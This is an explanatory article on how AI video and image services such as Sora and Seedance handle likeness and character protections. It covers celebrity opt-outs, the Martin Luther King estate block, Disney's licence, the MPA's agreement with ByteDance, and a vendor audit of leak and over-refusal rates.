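This is probably how the rule failed for the actor Bryan Cranston. Sora users made videos of him without his permission, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*. Cranston, OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agency organisations then issued a joint statement. OpenAI said it had strengthened its controls on copying a voice or likeness without express consent, and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, but gave no specific timeframe.

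### Who gets a block

The King case began with realistic videos of the civil rights leader stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and making racist remarks. His estate complained, and OpenAI and the estate announced the block on 16 October, 16 days after the launch.

OpenAI said that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that their families should ultimately have control. King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech". She also pointed out that her father had not been an elected official and that his image is not in the public domain. American law gives her some support. In a 1982 case about plastic busts of King, Georgia's highest court held that the right of publicity survives a person's death.

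Sora's block on depictions of King stopped demeaning videos, but it also stopped a teacher from using Sora to reconstruct one of his speeches. A narrower restriction would have had to distinguish insults from satire or history. Blocking all depictions of a person is easier to apply, but it also gives the estate control over respectful uses.

OpenAI's offer to other estates depended on someone making a request, so users could still have made videos of a dead person who had no heirs or whose heirs had never heard of Sora. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that it was unclear whom OpenAI would count as a historical figure and whether each estate would have to apply separately. Users had also made videos of Princess Diana, Malcolm X and Kurt Cobain.

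Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, instead asked the public to stop sending her videos of him. OpenAI could have blocked new Sora videos of him, but not copies already in circulation or videos from other services.

Living celebrities had agents to help them. In the week before the King block, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency opted their clients out of Sora, including Scarlett Johansson, Brad Pitt and Greta Gerwig. The clients would not have needed to opt out if the consent rule had worked as described, but Cranston's experience suggests that the agencies were right not to rely on it.

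A complaint-based system is much easier to use for an agency's clients than for everyone else, because the agency can send a company a long list of names at once. A private person has to discover a video, find the right form and explain who they are. The public record also overrepresents people like Cranston and King, because a complaint from someone unknown rarely makes the news. That record can't show how quickly OpenAI dealt with ordinary complaints.

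### From a block to a licence

Some people wanted to appear in Sora's videos. The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let users generate videos of him, and they showed him causing a scene on an aeroplane and facing the police over an invented hit-and-run. His permission was an exception to a general block, and the cameo system was designed to let people make such exceptions themselves.

Disney negotiated a larger exception, a three-year licence announced on 11 December 2025 that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The licence covered animated characters, creatures and masked characters, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so the terms are a poor guide to what a smaller rights owner could obtain.

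Because the licence excludes actors, a service can't simply delete a licensed character from its blocklist. Iron Man in his closed helmet would be allowed, but if the helmet opens, the person inside usually looks like Robert Downey Jr. The service would have to permit the costume while blocking the face, possibly within a single shot. Darth Vader is easier because he rarely takes off his mask, although his voice is also closely associated with an actor.

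Licences also give a company a reason to keep restrictions outside the model's weights. With a filter, OpenAI could allow Mickey Mouse when a licence starts and block him again when it ends, whereas erasing him from the weights would be harder to reverse.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the Sora app, amid legal and reputational pressure according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA*. The company was already retreating from video by the end of March 2026, less than four months after the Disney announcement, which left little time to learn whether one service can allow licensed characters while blocking actors. OpenAI still generates pictures in ChatGPT and introduced a new model for this, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026.

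### Hollywood's complaints about Seedance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in the second week of February 2026. An AI-generated video of a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt soon spread online. Pitt's agency had opted its clients out of OpenAI's Sora four months earlier, but that request did not bind ByteDance. Without a shared register or a law that applies to every service, a person has to repeat the request at each new company.

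Users also made videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. By 16 February the company was promising to block famous characters and imitations of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Although it had only made a promise, ByteDance responded faster than OpenAI had to the King estate.

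The studios were not satisfied, and on 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent a cease-and-desist letter of its own, accusing ByteDance of "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the association's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The letter also concerned ByteDance's image model, Seedream 5.0 Lite, VideoAge International reports.

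*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that six Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on their copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it. A filter could block those clips without stopping the training. According to IP Helpdesk (2026), ByteDance had not explained what it would change, and the MPA asked for clearer and verifiable measures.

Governments also applied pressure. Japan opened an inquiry into videos that resembled anime characters. On 17 March, Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn, members of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, urged ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 immediately (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). Blackburn is also a sponsor of the NO FAKES bill.

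ByteDance kept Seedance 2.0 running and brought it to CapCut, its video-editing app, with added safeguards. It was unclear whether these also applied to videos made elsewhere. ByteDance also began marking the videos with an invisible watermark and C2PA data, a standard record of where a file came from. Such marks can help a platform identify a video of Tom Cruise as generated, but they don't prevent anyone from generating such a video.

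### An agreement without published details

On 17 August 2026, almost six months after its letter, the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding with ByteDance. It covers image and video models offered through TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut and the video app Dreamina. Charles Rivkin, the association's chief executive, spoke of "meaningful guardrails" on Seedance and Seedream and said the two sides would keep strengthening them. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) reports that neither side readily shared specific details.

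Some of the protections seem to predate the agreement. ByteDance had launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, and the new version and its companion image model already included them, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). The memorandum may therefore mostly record what ByteDance had already done, along with a promise of further cooperation, which MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) lists among its terms.

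In February, the MPA had asked for measures it could verify. It may have received them privately, but outsiders can't check whether ByteDance complies with the agreement. The Next Web points out that secrecy also makes the safeguards easy to loosen without anyone noticing. ByteDance has a reasonable argument for withholding the exact rules, since publishing them would help people get around them, but it could still publish how often its safeguards fail and how often users successfully appeal refusals.

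A restriction may not cover every service that offers a model. ChatGPT's name filter, for example, did not apply to companies that used OpenAI's models through the API. ByteDance announced in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) that Seedance 2.5 would start on Jimeng AI, Doubao Pro and other platforms. It also planned to offer the model for use in other companies' software through its BytePlus service. News reports about the agreement name TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina but not Jimeng, Doubao or BytePlus, although VideoAge International adds that the list is not complete.

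The agreement is not a licence. It does not obviously compensate the studios for any films that ByteDance used in training, and it leaves the dispute over that training open. Disney had licensed Marvel and Star Wars characters to OpenAI two months before it objected to their appearance in Seedance, which shows that a studio's demand for a block can also be a step toward selling permission. A company that pays for a character, or offers something else in return, will expect the owner to stop competitors from using it for free.

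Refusing a request that names Iron Man is a solvable engineering problem, as The Next Web says in calling output filters "the easy part". That claim is much less convincing when a request only describes a flying man in red and gold armour, or when the service must also allow new armoured heroes. Blocking outputs is still easier than rebuilding a model without the studios' films.

Seedance 2.5 also accepts up to 30 pictures, ten video clips and ten audio clips as references for a single video. A model that can copy a face from a photograph doesn't need to have learned it in training, so erasing Tom Cruise from its weights would not be enough to keep him out of its videos. The service would also have to compare uploads, or the finished video, with pictures and recordings of people who have not consented.

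### VN.ai's audit of 15 models

In October 2026 the startup VN.ai published its first quarterly audit of how image and video generators handle protected characters. The company sells checks for copyright problems in AI output, so it benefits if studios and AI companies think the problem is serious. Independent testers have not yet repeated the audit with the same requests.

VN.ai tested 15 popular models and reported two kinds of failure, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary of Deadline's coverage. The failures were producing a studio's character and putting a known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs, which was classed as a "brand safety" failure.

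| Model | Reported result |
|---|---|
| All 15 models | Produced a protected character at least once when the user had not directly named it |
| Midjourney v8.1 | Reproduced studio characters more often than any other model; brand safety failures for 37% of text prompts |
| MiniMax H3 | Brand safety failures in 55% of cases when making video from a supplied picture |
| Seedance 2.5 | Marked improvement after the studios' letters, but still produced protected characters |

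The result for all 15 models fits what researchers found in earlier systems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* that leading generators could closely imitate characters owned by Sony, Marvel and Nintendo, from either names or descriptions. Descriptions still get newer models to produce such characters at least occasionally, even after several lawsuits. Google's image model Nano Banana was among those that failed.

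However, "at least once" is a very strict test if a model gets many requests. Suppose that a model produces a protected character in response to one indirect request in 1,000. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a test of 100 requests, and about a 63% chance in a test of 1,000. If it fails once in 100 requests, a test of 1,000 would almost certainly find a failure. The result therefore shows that none of the 15 models is perfect, but it can't distinguish a model that fails rarely from one that fails every time. Even at the lower failure rate, a service that handles a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 pictures that an owner could complain about.

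The 37% for Midjourney is more informative, but it is the rate of brand safety failures, not the share of all Midjourney pictures that contain a studio's character. VN.ai also chose the requests, and a test designed to find characters in unsuitable scenes will find many more such pictures than ordinary use would produce. The studios suing Midjourney can use the figure as evidence that its restrictions are weak, but not as an estimate of how many infringing pictures its users make.

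MiniMax's 55% and Midjourney's figure come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that MiniMax is worse. In the MiniMax test, the user supplied a picture and the model only had to animate it, so a failure mostly reflects weak checks on uploads. Midjourney's figure comes from text prompts, for which the model had to produce the character from what it had learned. A fair ranking would compare all the models on text prompts and, separately, compare those that accept pictures.

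Brand safety is also separate from copyright. A picture of Mickey Mouse taking drugs might be a parody with a good fair-use defence, while a cheerful picture of him on an unlicensed lunchbox might infringe. Studios care about unsuitable scenes for commercial reasons, and a licence like Disney's could allow the character but prohibit those scenes. The measure would then be useful for checking whether the service keeps to the contract.

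VN.ai's founder, Nelson Chu, thinks AI companies tolerate famous characters because they attract paying users. He expects stricter standards to spread as some developers adopt them and others have to follow. The incentive he describes is plausible, and Seedance got a lot of attention from the Cruise and Pitt video. But the audit measures only pictures, so it can't show whether a developer tolerated the characters or tried to block them and failed.

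### Tests on real people

There is less evidence about living people than about characters. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports a study in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood's material, including imitations of Cruise and Pitt. This suggests that ByteDance at least fixed the example that had embarrassed it. The result is weaker evidence for other actors, because ByteDance had the most reason to add Cruise and Pitt to a list.

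The reported improvement doesn't contradict VN.ai's finding that Seedance 2.5 still produced some protected characters, because a service can reliably block direct requests and still miss some indirect ones. The improvement is probably real, since both reports describe it and ByteDance had a strong reason to make it. However, if the two reports draw on the same tests, they count as only one piece of evidence.

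Seedance 2.0 had done less well on indirect requests. On 31 March 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that industry observers had still obtained what they called "likeness-adjacent" figures, which evoke a real person or a protected character. Such a figure is not necessarily a failure, because anyone may generate a man who looks a little like Tom Cruise. But if people still recognise him, the video can be unlawful even though the face is slightly different. To tell these cases apart, a test would have to show the videos to people who had not seen the prompts and ask whom they recognised.

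### Refusals, block lists and hidden filters

A low failure rate can also come from refusing too much. A video service that rejected every request for a superhero would rarely produce Iron Man, but it would be useless to someone inventing a new hero. The erase-and-retain score can reveal this over-refusal. Suppose two services each let 2% of protected characters through. The first fulfils 99% of lawful requests for similar characters, and the second fulfils only 40%. An audit that counts only leaks would rank them equally, but the first scores 0.985 on erase-and-retain and the second 0.568.

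The reported improvement in Seedance 2.5 may mean that ByteDance has become better at recognising protected characters, or only that the model refuses more requests. To find out, a tester would have to compare how often Seedance 2.5 and the previous version refuse the same lawful requests, such as requests for an original caped hero, an ordinary plumber, or a private person who shares an actor's name and has consented. The VN.ai figures in circulation measure failures to block, so they don't show which explanation is right.

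False refusals could be more common for video than for still pictures, because a filter has more frames in which to make a mistake. At 24 frames a second, a 30-second clip has 720 frames. If a face detector wrongly recognised a blocked person in one frame out of 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 7% of clips that length with no blocked person in them. Mistakes in neighbouring frames usually occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower. A service could reduce it further by requiring a match in several frames, but would then be more likely to miss a blocked person who appears only briefly.

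Outside tests also give little information about how many people and characters a service blocks. If a tester tries 100 randomly chosen film stars and the service refuses all of them, the tester can reasonably conclude that it blocks at least about 97% of the group the names came from. The test does not measure how many theatre actors or local politicians the service blocks. The service may not even have a list of names, since a detector that recognises any public figure could produce the same refusals.

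Users also can't easily tell which part of the system stopped a request. An immediate refusal probably comes from a check on the prompt, while one after a long wait may come from a check on the finished video. But if a user asks for Spider-Man and gets an unfamiliar hero in a plain blue suit, the service may have rewritten the prompt, steered the generation away from Spider-Man or changed the model's weights, and the user can't tell which from the video.

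A company that offers Seedance through its own app may get only the model, without CapCut's filters. Testers could check for this by sending the same requests through ByteDance's app and through the API. If only the app refused them, at least part of the restriction would be outside the model.
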